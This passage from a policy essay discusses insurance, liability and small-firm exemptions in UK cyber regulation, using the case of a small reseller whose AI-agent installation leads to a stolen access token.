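Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions cover, pays claims from customers who blame the reseller's work. It normally covers only claims made while the policy is in force, though the mistake may have happened earlier. If the reseller installs the agent in 2026 and closes in 2027, and the firm discovers the theft in 2028, there may be no policy left to cover the claim. The contract should require the reseller to keep its cover for several years after the work ends. A company that has closed cannot renew a policy, so the partners would have to buy this "run-off" cover before closing.

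Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion intended for policies that include professional liability. It would exclude claims arising from almost any use or deployment of AI. A reseller whose only business is installing agents could have almost no cover under a policy with this wording.

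The token theft shows how uncertain such wording can be. The thief used an ordinary credential and never dealt with the model, so the reseller could call the theft a normal data breach. The insurer could answer that the token existed only because of the agent. Before signing, the reseller should describe its work to the insurer and ask for written confirmation that this case is covered, though few customers would think to ask for a copy of it.

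The firm can also buy cyber insurance, which pays for investigators and notices even if the reseller goes out of business. But the firm will have to answer questions about security when it applies, and the advisers may have to rely on the reseller for the answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an American manufacturer, on the grounds that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor login, and the company agreed to give up the policy. A nine-person firm could easily make the same mistake when answering questions about a server it has never seen.

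### What a judgment is worth

If the firm wins in court and the reseller is an uninsured limited company with £10,000 in the bank, the firm will get about £10,000 at most, less the cost of collecting it. The two partners will usually keep their own savings. A freelancer who never formed a company risks personal assets too, though these may fall well short of £90,000.

The reseller's shortage of money also gives it less reason to take care beforehand. Suppose that deleting its copy of the token and narrowing the permissions would cost £600 of the partners' time and remove a 2% chance of the £90,000 loss. The expected saving is 0.02 × £90,000 = £1,800, which is more than the £600 cost, so a reseller that skips the work is negligent under Learned Hand's test. But the reseller can lose only £10,000, so its own expected saving is 0.02 × £10,000 = £200, and it does better financially by skipping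 the work. If its liability is capped at its £1,600 fee, its expected saving falls to £32.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. It weakens the case for simply making the cheapest cost avoider liable, because liability works only if that party can pay. Reputation may still give a small reseller a reason to take care, since it depends on recommendations, but only if customers find out whose token the thief used.

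Insurance can compensate the victim even if the reseller has no money. In Britain, a 2010 act lets a customer claim directly from an insolvent company's insurer, so a reseller with a £250,000 policy is worth suing even after it has closed, provided the policy covers the claim. But insurance may also make the reseller less careful, because with a £1,000 excess it has even less to lose than it did without insurance. An insurer could counter this by charging more to resellers that store customers' tokens, but it would need a way to check which ones do.

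### Should small firms be exempt?

The British figures are the best evidence for the exemption. The UK government's *Research on managed service providers 2025* (2025) reports 12,867 managed service providers in March 2025, of which about 1,214 might fall within the bill. In an earlier study using 2022 data, small and micro providers made up 87% of firms but earned only 10% of the revenue (reported in Digitalisation World's *Study Reveals*). The government can therefore regulate most of the market by value while supervising about one provider in eleven. Including every provider would make the regulator's list more than ten times longer, which may achieve little if the regulator cannot inspect the companies already on it.

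Compliance also costs a small company more in proportion to its size. Someone must be available to send a 24-hour notice whether the company has two staff or two thousand. If the rules drove small resellers out of business, some customers might connect the agent themselves or pay a friend in cash to do it. Others might turn to larger suppliers, where one break-in exposes more businesses. Some members of Parliament worry about that concentration. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 9* records a proposed amendment that would have required a provider to reduce its number of customers, if necessary by ending contracts, once a failure could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life.

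One objection is that revenue doesn't measure how much harm a reseller can cause. A reseller that charges £1,600 for an integration with access to 1,200 people's bank details contributes almost nothing to the industry's turnover. Small resellers also tend to have small customers, who are the least able to check the work. The Kaseya attack harmed hundreds of such businesses through a few dozen service firms.

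The government's evidence suggests that exempt firms will not do the work voluntarily. The British technology ministry's impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (DSIT, 2025), argues that guidance is not enough, because only 12% of businesses surveyed had heard of the government's main security guidance or its basic certificate, Cyber Essentials. The assessment was making the case for regulating larger providers, but its argument applies at least as well to small ones. Frontier Economics' *Managed service providers* reports that only one in four managed service providers of all sizes mentions a security accreditation. Some of the others may have one without advertising it, but a certificate that customers never see does little to help a careful reseller compete.

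An exemption for small companies can be partial. The Safeguards Rule exempts them from the reports but still requires them to choose suppliers carefully, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires small manufacturers to report but does not fine them for reporting late. Britain could likewise leave small resellers off the register but require any that keep access to a customer's system to protect their keys, remove the keys when the work ends, and tell the customer promptly if the keys are stolen. The GDPR already implies much of this, but only where personal data is involved, and few two-person companies would find these duties in it.

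The notice could be a telephone call. Business Quarter reports a survey of 1,000 British adults in which 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. The advisers might well delete an email from a regulator or a cloud company, but they would probably believe a call from the person who spent two days in their office.
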